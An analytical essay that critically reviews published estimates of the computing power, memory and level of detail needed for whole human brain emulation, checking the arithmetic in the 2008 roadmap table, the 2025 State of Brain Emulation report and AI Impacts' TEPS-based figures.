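In the informal poll at the 2007 workshop, the consensus appeared to be that an emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that some elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first, although most of a mature emulation could run at levels 4 and 5 once people understood the basics.

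Fiala thought an emulation probably needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to an individual brain, and level 6 or finer to capture all the effects of ion channels, proteins and the randomness of synapses. Others thought that capturing individual properties would need at least level 5.

The participants gave opinions about biology, and the compute range comes from looking up their levels of detail in the table. The consensus levels correspond to 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s as printed, or 10^19 to 10^25 with level 4 corrected, so even the consensus spans six or seven orders of magnitude. The two participants who wanted finer detail chose levels that correspond to 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s.

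The roadmap thanks thirteen participants by name. They include brain-scanning specialists such as Fiala and Kenneth Hayworth, the economist Robin Hanson, and the philosophers Toby Ord, Nick Shackel and Rebecca Roache. Merkle and Freitas, who had published low estimates of the brain's computing power, are also on the list. If these thirteen were the voters, the four dissenters made up nearly a third of them.

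The answers probably leaned towards the coarser levels because a neuroscientist who believes that an emulation would have to track individual molecules has little reason to spend two days planning one. The poll is reasonable evidence of what people interested in emulation expected in 2007, but weak evidence of how much detail an emulation of the brain would need.

### Why these figures exceed the usual range

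Later writers commonly quote 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the human brain. The poll's consensus range starts a hundred times higher than the top of that range, mainly because Sandberg and Bostrom were asking about emulation. By their criterion, software emulates an individual if it keeps most of the memories and skills of one particular brain and resembles that brain more than any other. A program can do human work without meeting this criterion.

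They were also mostly concerned with the first emulation, not the most efficient one. Early builders would not yet know which details they could leave out, so they might have to include more than necessary. Later versions could be more efficient, and the roadmap mentions simplified neuron models that reproduce most of the firing patterns of Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with about a hundredth of the computation.

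The limit method shows how far the figures for the finer levels are from measuring the brain's own computation. The printed figure for level 5 is slightly higher than the Landauer ceiling of 7 × 10^21 bits per second, and the one for level 10 is 10^21 times higher. At the finest levels, nearly all the operations go into calculating how molecules move, which happens in a brain without any calculation.

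### Drawing the level at random

A forecaster can avoid committing to one level by giving each some probability. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios and drew the required level at random in each. He followed the workshop consensus and centred the draw on detailed electrophysiology, with a variance of one level. If the distribution was bell-shaped and centred on level 5, about two thirds of the draws fell within one level of it, or roughly 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s.

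Each scenario also had a random budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a random curve for the future price of computing, and random dates for the necessary progress in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived when the last of these requirements was in place. In the scenarios where it arrived, the median date was 2064, and the middle half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios and neuroscience in 35 percent.

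In 20 percent of scenarios, hardware never became good enough. This share rose to 51 percent when Sandberg used an older price dataset, although the median date for the remaining scenarios moved only to 2059.

Sandberg also wrote that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, and described this as roughly the proteome level. But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 instructions per second, while the 2008 figure for the proteome is 10^26 FLOP/s. He probably meant 10^27 instructions per second, which is within a factor of ten of the 2008 figure.

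Drawing the level at random is better than fixing it, because the final dates then reflect uncertainty about the level. But the spread still comes from the poll, and it may be too narrow. Under a bell curve centred on level 5, fewer than 1 percent of scenarios would need level 8 or finer, though two people at the workshop thought that elements of those levels might be necessary at first. Sandberg acknowledged that the model mostly combines his own guesses, and recommended treating its predictions very sceptically.

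### The 2025 report's two models

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the field seventeen years after the roadmap. They found hardware requirements still "radically uncertain", because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. Instead of covering every level, they calculated the cost of two models as reference points:

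- A simple model has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The authors treat it as a simplified lower bound.
- A moderately complex model has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that grow temporarily stronger or weaker with use.

For *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) counted the operations in each model's equations, assumed 16-bit arithmetic, and scaled up by the number of neurons and synapses. The project's website gives totals of about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory for a human-scale simulation. The 2008 roadmap had put memory at 8 petabytes for level 4 and 10 petabytes for level 5.

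The 2025 report's compute figure equals the roadmap's corrected figure for level 4. The agreement is partly luck, because the 2025 report describes time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a tenth as long as the roadmap's. Its total must therefore be based on fewer synapses or less computation per update.

Other figures from the same project are lower. Ten exaFLOP/s (10^19) for 86 billion neurons is more than 100 million FLOP/s per neuron. *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an article by the project's leader, Schons, puts a fairly simple neuron at 1 to 10 million operations per second, which would make the human total 10^17 to 10^18, though a footnote repeats the 10^19 figure. For the mouse, the preprint of the report gives about 10^14 FLOP/s and the website 5 × 10^15 to 10^16. The lower figures may leave out most of the work at synapses. Even without any synapse updates, a five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley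 neuron takes about 6 million FLOP/s by Izhikevich's count.

The compute requirement also depends heavily on whether the program updates everything at fixed intervals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing only when spikes and synaptic events occur could reduce it by a couple of orders of magnitude or more. A hundredfold reduction would bring 10^19 down to 10^17, within a factor of ten of the commonly quoted range. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons limit the reduction because their state changes continuously, so the program has to keep updating them. With five compartments each, 86 billion of them need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The method also saves much less in densely connected networks that fire a lot, because the program has to manage a very large number of events.

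### What the newer figure leaves out

Neither of the 2025 models is as detailed as level 5 of the roadmap, the middle of the 2007 consensus. Level 5 has 10,000 compartments per neuron, while the more complex 2025 model has five. With the same compute per compartment, 86 billion neurons with 10,000 compartments each would need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that highly detailed models could require hundreds of compartments and that neither of their models gives an upper bound.

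The 2025 report relied partly on Carlsmith for the view that a few compartments are enough to capture dendritic computation. However, Carlsmith was studying task performance, and a simplification that preserves a brain's abilities might still lose something that distinguishes one person from another. If so, part of the drop from the roadmap's level 5 to the newer figure comes from applying a conclusion about task performance to the emulation of a particular person.

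Both models also omit neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave), non-neuronal glial cells, and long-lasting changes in synapses. Without those changes, the simulated brain could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that an emulation with no synaptic change at all would probably be a severely confused mind.

The project's own definitions differ on how much detail an emulation needs. On the website, a minimal emulation must use at least point neurons, which have no internal structure. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models with detailed multi-compartment neurons, complete growth and pruning of connections, and interacting systems of neuromodulators. The 10^19 FLOP/s figure is therefore for a simulation that does not meet his definition of biologically faithful.

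Some people in the field think a coarse model may be enough. Andregg (2023) suggested in an emulation workshop talk, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, that the compute may be easier to obtain than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough. This does not settle which level of detail is needed.

The 2025 report also gives the roadmap's compute requirements as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, omitting the 10^43 for single molecules. The omission is defensible in practice, since simulations of individual atoms usually cover nanoseconds or less and a few microseconds at most, but readers would not learn that the original range was thirteen orders of magnitude wider. The report quotes a storage range of 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28. Both figures match entries in the roadmap's separate list of earlier estimates, which are in bits, but the inputs for the larger one multiply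 to only 1.12 × 10^17 bits.

### From computing power to memory and data

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for large scanning facilities to be the most likely obstacles to large-scale emulation. By 2025, the largest computers could supply 10^19 FLOP/s. Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 processors built by the AI company xAI, had a theoretical peak above 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

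Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks. Every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, it ran 120 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the processors were waiting for messages from one another. It was this slow even though the model averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain, and used a wiring diagram that the researchers had extrapolated from an MRI scan.

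*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the project, calls the lack of biological data the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain, even in a worm with about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend collecting complete data on wiring, activity and molecules from individual worms, fish larvae and fruit flies, and then testing which details a model needs to behave like the animal. Such tests could replace the 2007 poll as the basis for choosing a level of detail, at least for small brains.

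## The 2008 roadmap's table of earlier estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom collected earlier estimates in an appendix to the roadmap. Their table has eighteen rows, five of which give only a memory figure. The other thirteen give computing figures from 10^12 to 10^28, the same span that AI Impacts quotes. Sandberg and Bostrom did not average the rows, weight them or choose a preferred value. They based their hardware forecasts on their own figures, which they worked out for each level of detail.

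Seven of the thirteen computing figures come from multiplying a number of synapses by a rate of activity. Three of these are by Bostrom, Kurzweil and Freitas. The other four are by the computer scientist Alan Dix, by Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop, and by Malickas and Seitz, who wrote for the web. The two highest figures in the table come from counting much smaller parts. The philosopher Thagard (2002), in *How Molecules Matter to Mental Computation*, counted protein molecules, and the physicist Tuszynski (2006) counted the states of microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton.

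| Source | Method | Level | Figure as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | Retina, scaled up | 3 | 10^12 to 10^14 operations/s |
| Moravec | Retina, scaled up | 3 | 10^8 MIPS |
| Merkle | Energy of nerve impulses | None | 2 × 10^15 operations/s (10^13 to 10^16) |
| Freitas | Synapses, 10 firings/s | 4 | 10^14 bits/s |
| Seitz | Synapses, 40 firings/s | 5 | 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations/s |
| Dix | Synapses, 100 cycles/s | 4 | 10^16 synaptic operations/s |
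| Bostrom | Synapses, 100 signals/s, 5 bits each | 5 | 10^17 operations/s |
| Fiala | Data on synapses, 100 updates/s | 4 | 256,000 terabytes/s |
| Kurzweil | Synapses, 200 calculations/s | 4 | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Malickas | Synapses, 100 to 1,000 firings/s | 4 | 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations/s |
| No source named | Hodgkin–Huxley compartments | None | 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Thagard | Protein molecules | 8 | 10^23 FLOP/s |
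| Tuszynski | Microtubule states | 10 | 10^28 FLOP/s |

The table has rows for two of Merkle's three methods, the retina and energy estimates, but not for his synapse count of 10^16. The range in brackets beside the energy estimate is his overall conclusion, and its lower end comes from the retina estimate.

### The memory-only rows

The memory figures differ even more than the computing figures because their sources measured different things. Cherniak allowed one bit for each of 10^13 synapses. The psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about 2 bits per second while conscious, for a total of 1.5 × 10^9 bits. Eugene Leitl estimated that an emulation would have to store 5 × 10^15 bits. The inputs in his row of the table give only about 5 × 10^14 bits, although he may have stored more per synapse than the row mentions.

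The table lists a memory estimate of 10^20 bits from the mathematician John von Neumann, for storing every nerve impulse over a lifetime. He based it on 10^10 nerve cells each receiving about 14 bits per second, or roughly 10^11 bits per second in total, a rate that Carlsmith lists separately. If Sandberg and Bostrom had entered this rate in the computing column, it would have been the lowest number there.

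The table lists an estimate of 10^8432 bits from Wang and colleagues, which Sandberg and Bostrom noted in a footnote far exceeds the physical limit on the information any material system can hold. The figure appears to be a number of possibilities mistaken for a number of bits. If a neuron connects to 1,000 of the brain's 10^11 neurons, there are about 10^8432 possible sets of partners. Recording which set a neuron has takes only the base-2 logarithm of that number, about 28,000 bits. For 10^11 neurons, this comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits, close to the 4 × 10^15 that Dix allowed for the brain's wiring.

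### Six units for computing power

According to the table's caption, Sandberg and Bostrom converted units into FLOPS and bits "whenever possible", but the computing column still has six units. Four rows are in FLOP/s, three in operations, three in synaptic operations, and one each in bits, MIPS and terabytes per second. Comparing only the exponents treats these units as equivalent.

The table lists Freitas's estimate as 10^14 bits per second, which looks identical to Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second. But Freitas's own conversion, in the sentence Carlsmith quotes, was "about one teraflop", or 10^12 FLOP/s. His row therefore belongs either beside Moravec's or at the very bottom of the table, two orders of magnitude lower, depending on how the units are treated rather than on any fact about the brain.

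Fiala's figure is a rate of data transfer. He allowed 128 bits for each synapse, 120 of them to identify the synapse and the two neurons it joins and 8 to describe its state. With 10^14 synapses updated every 10 milliseconds, the rate would be 160,000 terabytes a second, but the table gives 256,000. That figure fits 1.6 × 10^14 synapses exactly, and his memory figure of 2 × 10^16 bits also fits, so the compilers probably rounded his synapse count to 10^14.

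Fiala's data flow is 2 × 10^18 bits per second. Dividing by 64, as Freitas did, would give 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. If the computer has to update only the 8 bits of state and not the addresses, the result is 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Neither conversion accounts for how much arithmetic each update takes.

Kurzweil's row comes from his 1999 book, where he counted each use of a connection as one calculation. He gives the same total in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* as 2 × 10^16 "neuron connections per second". His 2005 figure of 10^19 uses nearly the same count of events but assigns about 1,000 calculations to each. Labelling the 1999 figure as FLOP/s hides the assumption that each use of a connection equals one calculation.

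Even MIPS, which are a measure of computer performance, convert poorly to FLOPS. In their next appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two ratings across many machines and found that the ratio between them varied by at least two orders of magnitude. They thought it safe to assume that FLOPS grow as MIPS to the power of 0.8. Their formula would turn Moravec's 10^8 MIPS into about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, well below the 10^14 that most readers would assume. Because 10^8 MIPS is far beyond the ordinary computers of the time, this result is better evidence of how uncertain the conversion is than of the right answer.

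### Figures that do not follow from their inputs

Most of the synapse rows multiply correctly. Two other computing entries do not fit their inputs, and both discrepancies are large.

The Seitz row lists 50 to 200 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses per neuron and 40 firings a second. These multiply to between 4 × 10^16 and 1.6 × 10^17 synaptic operations per second, or 8 × 10^16 for 10^11 neurons. The table gives 2 × 10^12, which is exactly 50 billion neurons times 40 firings a second, so it appears to count neuron firings and leave out the synapses. The row lists the synapses as "shared", which may mean that each one is counted for two neurons, but halving the product would still leave it at least 10,000 times the printed figure.

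The memory entry in the same row does include the synapses. Fifty billion neurons with 20,000 synapses each have 10^15 synapses, and recording 256 distinguishable levels takes 8 bits per synapse. This gives 8 × 10^15 bits, or 4 × 10^15 if two neurons share each synapse, which are the two ends of the printed range. Either Seitz or the compilers left the synapses out of the compute entry, but it is unclear which. The row is therefore not evidence that the brain performs only 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations a second. If the compute entry used the row's own inputs, it would be among the highest synapse-count estimates instead of one of the lowest figures in the table.

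The Hodgkin–Huxley row has no named source and seems to be Sandberg and Bostrom's own calculation. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each and uses Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOPs for running the Hodgkin–Huxley equations in one compartment. The product is 1.2 × 10^18, as printed, but this is the number of operations per second only if 1,200 operations simulate a compartment for a whole second.

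The operations counted in this row cover a millisecond, as the roadmap's chapter on neural simulation shows, so the row should read 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a thousand times more. The corrected figure matches the literal reading of level 5, which has the same number of compartments. As printed, the row makes a detailed model of ion channels seem to need about as little compute as the simple spiking network at level 4.

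The memory entry is further off. Each compartment has four variables and ten parameters at one byte each, so 10^15 compartments need 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The table lists 1.12 × 10^28, which is too large by a factor of 10^11. That factor is the number of neurons, so someone may have multiplied by it twice. The roadmap elsewhere puts the number of atoms in a brain at about 10^26, so storing the printed amount would take more than 100 bits per atom.

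The table also has smaller oddities. It lists "1,000 MIPS neurons" for Moravec, but he wrote that a neuron is worth 1,000 instructions per second, a million times less. His figure for the retina was 1,000 MIPS. Kurzweil's row gives a memory of 10^12 bits, or one bit for every hundred synapses in his estimate. The estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom cite in the same appendix run from 0.25 to 5 bits per synapse, and Kurzweil's essay puts the brain's memory at 10^14 analog values. The 10^12 figure is therefore doubtful, but not proven wrong, because he may have used a different figure in his 1999 book.

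The inputs may be unsound even where the multiplication is correct. In the passage Carlsmith quotes, Dix gave 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, but the table uses only the upper figure. The lower one would reduce his result to 10^15. Malickas's estimate is the only one based on a synapse count that gives a range, and its three orders of magnitude come entirely from his uncertainty about synapses and firing rates. Carlsmith dates Malickas's essay to 2007, apparently the year Sandberg and Bostrom consulted it, but their reference list dates it to 1996.

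All seven synapse rows assume at least 10 events a second, while Carlsmith prefers an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. At one spike a second and one operation per spike, the same synapse counts would give between 10^13 and 4 × 10^15 operations per second. The top of that range is based on Seitz's figure of 200 billion neurons, more than twice the modern count.

### What the level labels mean

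Sandberg and Bostrom gave most rows a level from their own scheme. Comparing the rows with the roadmap's own figures for the same levels shows that the rows are not independent estimates of what emulation at those levels requires. This includes Bostrom's 10^17, which they placed at level 5.

| Row | Level | Operations/s in the row | Roadmap's figure for that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 | 10^14 | 10^15 |
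| Kurzweil | 4 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^18 |
| Bostrom | 5 | 10^17 | 10^22 |
| Thagard | 8 | 10^23 | 10^27 |
| Tuszynski | 10 | 10^28 | 10^43 |

The earlier authors mostly counted events in the brain and assigned one or a few operations to each, while the roadmap's figures for each level are for software that keeps recalculating the state of every part. The roadmap's corresponding figure is fifteen orders of magnitude higher than Tuszynski's because it tracks 10^25 molecules instead of 10^19 bytes, updates them 10^15 times a second instead of 10^9, and allows a thousand operations per update instead of one.

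The labels also seem inconsistent. Bostrom and Kurzweil used the same formula, and neither modelled ion channels or compartments, but Bostrom's row is labelled level 5 and Kurzweil's is labelled level 4. It is safest to read them as a rough indication of the biology each author had in mind.

### Thagard's protein count

Carlsmith drew partly on the table for his review, but his figures for the two most extreme sources differ from it. He gives 10^21 calculations per second for Thagard and 10^21 FLOP/s for Tuszynski, while the table gives 10^23 and 10^28. The original sources support the table's figures in both cases.

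Thagard argued that Kurzweil and Moravec, who expected computers to match the brain within a few decades, had overlooked its chemistry. Proteins inside a cell can act as switches, enzymes can amplify a signal by activating hundreds of other molecules, and hormones let a neuron influence cells with which it has no synapse. He therefore proposed counting proteins as processors, at about a billion in each of 100 billion neurons, and gave the product as 10^17.

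He then supposed that a single hormone-secreting neuron could influence a million others, though he wrote that he did not know how to estimate this number. Multiplying 10^17 by a million gives his result, "on the order of 10^23 calculations per second". Carlsmith quotes the beginning of the passage, but no step in it leads to 10^21.

Thagard's own arithmetic contains a larger error. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, so his method should have given 10^26. The method also includes no rate, so its result is in calculations per second only if every protein acts once a second on each of a million neurons. At the 200 calculations a second that Kurzweil assumed for synapses, the corrected figure would be 2 × 10^28, which is higher than Tuszynski's.

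Even if the sum were corrected, it would still be a poor estimate. A hormone carries the influence of the whole cell that releases it, so multiplying its million targets by the number of proteins in that cell counts the same influence a billion times. Many of the chemical effects that Thagard described are also slow. Some synapses act over seconds, and some signalling molecules that neurons release act over hours or days. A program would not need to update these slow effects often, so they might add much less computation than the number of molecules suggests.

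Thagard compared computer models of the mind to maps, whose best level of detail depends on their purpose, and said explicitly that his arguments did not show that models must be molecular. He challenged other people's estimates of the brain's raw power with his figure of 10^23, but that figure is little help in estimating how much compute is enough to perform the brain's tasks.

### Tuszynski's microtubule count

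The 10^28 comes from a lecture that Tuszynski gave in July 2006 at a workshop in Vermont organised by Terasem Movement, and which he described as containing an envelope computation. It goes as follows:

1. Microtubules consist of paired protein units called dimers. Each dimer has two short tails that can stand up or lie flat, which gives four states. Tuszynski allowed another four for an electron hopping inside the dimer and two for its chemical energy, making 4 × 4 × 2 = 32.
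2. A ring of the tube has 13 dimers, and a medium-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings, so it has about 16,000 dimers. From this he got about 100 kilobytes per microtubule.
3. He put the total at a gigabyte per neuron, which implies about 10,000 microtubules in each. Ten billion neurons then hold 10^19 bytes.
4. The states change on a scale of nanoseconds, or about 10^9 times a second. The result, in Tuszynski's words, is "ten to the 28th flops per brain".

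The table therefore reports him correctly, and Carlsmith's 10^21 is a mistake. It may be a copying error, since the same sentence of Carlsmith's review gives 10^21 for the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers, who published a figure of about that size. The mistake probably didn't affect Carlsmith's conclusions, because he left microtubules out of his analysis.

The calculation itself is weak. The second step seems to treat 32 possible states as 32 bits, but something with 32 states stores only 5 bits. Correcting this would reduce a microtubule's memory to about 10 kilobytes and the final figure to 10^27. More seriously, the last step counts every change in a byte as a floating point operation. Molecules in any tissue change state all the time, and a change is a computation only if it affects what the brain does.

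Energy is also a problem. If each of the 10^28 changes erased a single bit, Landauer's principle would require at least 30 megawatts, while the brain runs on about 20 watts. This objection would not apply if most of the changes were reversible or just thermal jitter, but then Tuszynski's figure would not measure useful computation that a computer would have to replace.

Tuszynski had a research programme behind the lecture. In *Transitions in Microtubule C-termini conformations as a possible Dendritic signaling phenomenon* (2005), Priel, Tuszynski and Woolf had used molecular simulations to study how the tails change state. However, in *Conformational Dynamics and Thermal Cones of C-terminal Tubulin Tails in Neuronal Microtubules* (2007), Georgiev and Glazebrook calculated that the coupling between neighbouring tails is eight orders of magnitude weaker than thermal energy. In their model,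 a change in one tail cannot spread along the microtubule as a wave. They thought the neuron's electrical activity could still move the tails and so regulate the transport of materials inside the cell.

Both papers rely on models, so they do not settle what microtubules do. But if a tail cannot pass its state to its neighbours, it is hard to see how billions of tails could work together as a processor. The tails could affect a neuron's health and its slow adjustment without adding anything like 10^28 operations a second to what it computes.

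### The span from 10^12 to 10^28

Correcting Seitz's row leaves the lower end of the span at 10^12, because Merkle's retina range also starts there. Freitas's conversion puts a second estimate near that value. The upper end depends on Tuszynski alone. Carlsmith's reading of Tuszynski would shorten the span to nine orders of magnitude, but it does not match what Tuszynski published.

A better reason to set the top two figures aside is that neither author showed that a computer would need to reproduce the events he counted. Without them, the highest figure is the corrected Hodgkin–Huxley row, at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is the compute needed to simulate every neuron in detail. The other ten rows, with Seitz corrected, run from 10^12 to about 2 × 10^18, even with every bit of Fiala's data flow counted as an operation. That range still covers six orders of magnitude, but most of the remaining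 disagreement is about synapse counts, firing rates and units.

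## The AI Impacts catalogue and the review by Martins and colleagues

The AI Impacts catalogue opens with a range of 10^12 to 10^28, the lowest and highest entries in the 2008 table, and reprints the table with its errors. AI Impacts gives the whole range in FLOPS, although the table mixes six units. It says that it has not reviewed the estimates in the table and that some do not look credible on their face, but it does not name them. It also says that it has not studied the question in detail or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015.

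The page has four groups of figures:

| Entry | FLOP/s | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's levels 4 to 6 | 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 | Emulation |
| The 2008 table | 10^12 to 10^28 | Several different things |
| Drexler | Less than 10^15 | Task performance |
| Conversion from TEPS | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Computing power that usually accompanies the brain's rate of signalling |

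AI Impacts gives no average, median or preferred value, so a reader who wants one number has to choose among estimates that conflict. The lowest TEPS figure, for example, is nine times Drexler's ceiling.

### Why AI Impacts measured communication

The conversion from TEPS is AI Impacts' own. TEPS come from Graph 500, a benchmark in which a computer starts at one node of a huge random network and follows the links outward until it has covered all of it.

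AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) gives several reasons for measuring communication instead of arithmetic. Communication takes a lot of resources in big computers, because the number of connections has to grow faster than the number of processors. The brain also seems to use a lot of energy on communication. AI Impacts estimates that at least 10 percent of the brain's energy goes to sending signals along axons, and says the share could be much higher. If it were only 10 percent, that would be weak evidence that communication is what limits the brain.

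The more practical reason is that communication is easier to count. Spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance signals, whereas nobody knows what should count as one of its operations. AI Impacts also expected custom chips to speed up communication less than arithmetic, though it had not investigated this. If it was right, a forecast based on existing computers would be less likely to go out of date.

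AI Impacts' description of the TEPS figure as relatively independent of earlier estimates based on computation is only partly true. Only the conversion into FLOPS is new. The count of traversed edges is a number of synapses multiplied by a firing rate, which is how seven of the thirteen computing figures in the 2008 table were calculated.

### From traversed edges to FLOP/s

In AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, which announced the estimate, the calculation of the brain's TEPS is:

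1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The firing rate is AI Impacts' best guess for an average neuron. It stands in for the rate at an average synapse, which is too hard to measure. The two rates would differ if neurons that fire often tend to have more or fewer synapses than neurons that fire rarely.

For the conversion, AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* compared the eight highest-scoring machines in the Graph 500 with their FLOPS ratings. They achieved about 1 to 2 billion TEPS (GTEPS) for every trillion FLOPS (TFLOPS), with a median of 1.9 and a mean of 1.7. The catalogue quotes the mean in its text but divides by the median in a footnote:

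1. The low figure of 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS is 18,000 GTEPS. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 9,500 TFLOPS, or 0.95 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which the page gives as 0.9 × 10^16.
2. The high figure of 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS is 640,000 GTEPS. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 337,000 TFLOPS, or 33.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Using the mean would raise both figures by about a tenth. The range's midpoint on a log scale is about 6 × 10^16, and almost all of the range lies above the 10^14 to 10^16 that later writers usually quote.

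### Whether brains share the ratio

At 1.9 GTEPS per TFLOPS, a computer has about 530 FLOPs available for each link it traverses, so the conversion assigns about 530 FLOPs to every spike through a synapse. Carlsmith considers 1 to 100 FLOPs plausible. With his values, the same spike counts would give 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the high result comes mostly from the conversion ratio, not from measurements of the brain.

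The 530 FLOPs are also spare capacity, because a machine searching a network does almost no floating point arithmetic. Its FLOPS rating comes from a different benchmark, run at another time. The ratio describes how engineers balance a supercomputer for the customers they expect. It is a sensible guide to how many FLOPS a buyer would get with a machine that matches the brain's TEPS, but there is no particular reason for the brain to have the same ratio.

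The balance also changes over time. At the growth rates Zanichelli and colleagues give, processing speed roughly doubles every two years relative to memory bandwidth and to the speed of links between chips. If TEPS grow only as fast as memory bandwidth or those links, repeating the conversion with machines built ten years later would make the brain seem 20 to 45 times more powerful.

The eight machines are not eight independent tests, because IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list. Three of the five machines that AI Impacts could find prices for also used that design. Some machines used only part of their hardware in the Graph 500, so AI Impacts reduced their FLOPS ratings in proportion. China's Tianhe-2 used 6 percent of its cores, and without this adjustment its ratio of TEPS to FLOPS would be about a seventeenth as large. A single graphics chip, at roughly 1 GTEPS per TFLOPS,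 gave some support for the ratio outside supercomputers.

Other differences between brains and the benchmark seem less serious. The largest test network has about 2 × 10^12 nodes with 32 links each, while the brain has 10^11 neurons with 3,600 to 6,400 links each, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts expects the resources needed to follow a link to grow with the logarithm of the number of links. Since the brain has five to nine times as many links as the largest test network, it would then need less than a tenth more resources per link. One author also expected any difference in information between a spike and a traversal to have an effect of less than a factor of two.

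Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly. The TEPS count is a reasonable estimate of how many spikes reach synapses, and it would be more useful without the conversion to FLOPS.

### Drexler's comparisons

The engineer K. Eric Drexler used a version of the functional method in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He estimated what fraction of a 10^15 FLOP/s machine an AI system needs for a task, then compared it with the fraction of the brain that does the same task.

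Baidu's speech recogniser Deep Speech 2 transcribes speech about as well as people do and needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker, which is a millionth of the capacity of a 10^15 FLOP/s machine. Drexler assumed that the same job occupies about a thousandth of the brain. The brain's capacity would then be equivalent to 10^12 FLOP/s, and the machine would have a thousand times as much. His comparison with a translation system worked in the same way and gave a similar result. AI Impacts quotes the more cautious conclusion he drew from these comparisons, that machines in the 10^15 FLOP/s range exceed the brain's "basic functional capacity".

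The assumed share of the brain is the weak step, because nobody has measured how much of the brain does what a speech recogniser does. The regions that handle speech also learn new words, identify speakers and connect sounds with meanings. If only one part in 100,000 of the brain corresponds to the program, the estimate rises from 10^12 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

The ceiling of 10^15 is more robust than the estimate. Speech recognition would imply more than 10^15 only if it used less than a millionth of the brain, or about 86,000 neurons if the share is measured in neurons. The choice of tasks is a larger concern, because Drexler could only use tasks that software already did well, and those may need the least computation. A low figure for speech and translation might not hold for the rest of what the brain does.

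### The brain figures behind AI Impacts' prices and forecasts

AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* uses a brain estimate of 10^13.5 to 10^25 FLOPS, which leaves out the top three orders of magnitude of the headline range and the bottom one and a half. At 2015 prices, hardware in this range would have cost from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. The same page gives $4,700 to $170,000 an hour for hardware that matches the brain in TEPS.

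The lower end appears to be Moravec's estimate. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) converted his 10^8 MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOPS, or 10^13.5. This is five times what the roadmap's 0.8-power rule gives, but she did not need more precision because computing became ten times cheaper in only about four years. The upper end matches the roadmap's figure for level 6, the most detailed level in the workshop consensus. The range therefore runs from an estimate for task performance to one for a very detailed emulation, and its geometric mean, about 2 × 10^19, is not an estimate for either.

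Grace's post also priced Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 at $1,000 an hour, and gave a full range of $3 to $1 trillion an hour. At her price of about $10^-13 an hour per FLOPS, the top of that range again corresponds to 10^25 FLOPS.

AI Impacts used different figures in a later forecast, *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017). It defines human-level hardware as hardware that matches the brain's computation at the cost of a human worker, which it takes to be $100 an hour. Over three years, that would pay for $2.6 million of hardware. For the brain's computation, the forecast uses the range converted from TEPS, rounded to 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOPS. Dividing this range by $2.6 million gives a target of 0.4 to 13 × 10^10 FLOPS per dollar.

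With these narrower figures, hardware would reach the target between 14 years earlier and 22 years later. With a much wider set of brain estimates, the range was 31 years earlier to 99 years later. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set at 60 percent and the wider one at 40 percent, and put the chance that human-level hardware already existed at 30 percent.

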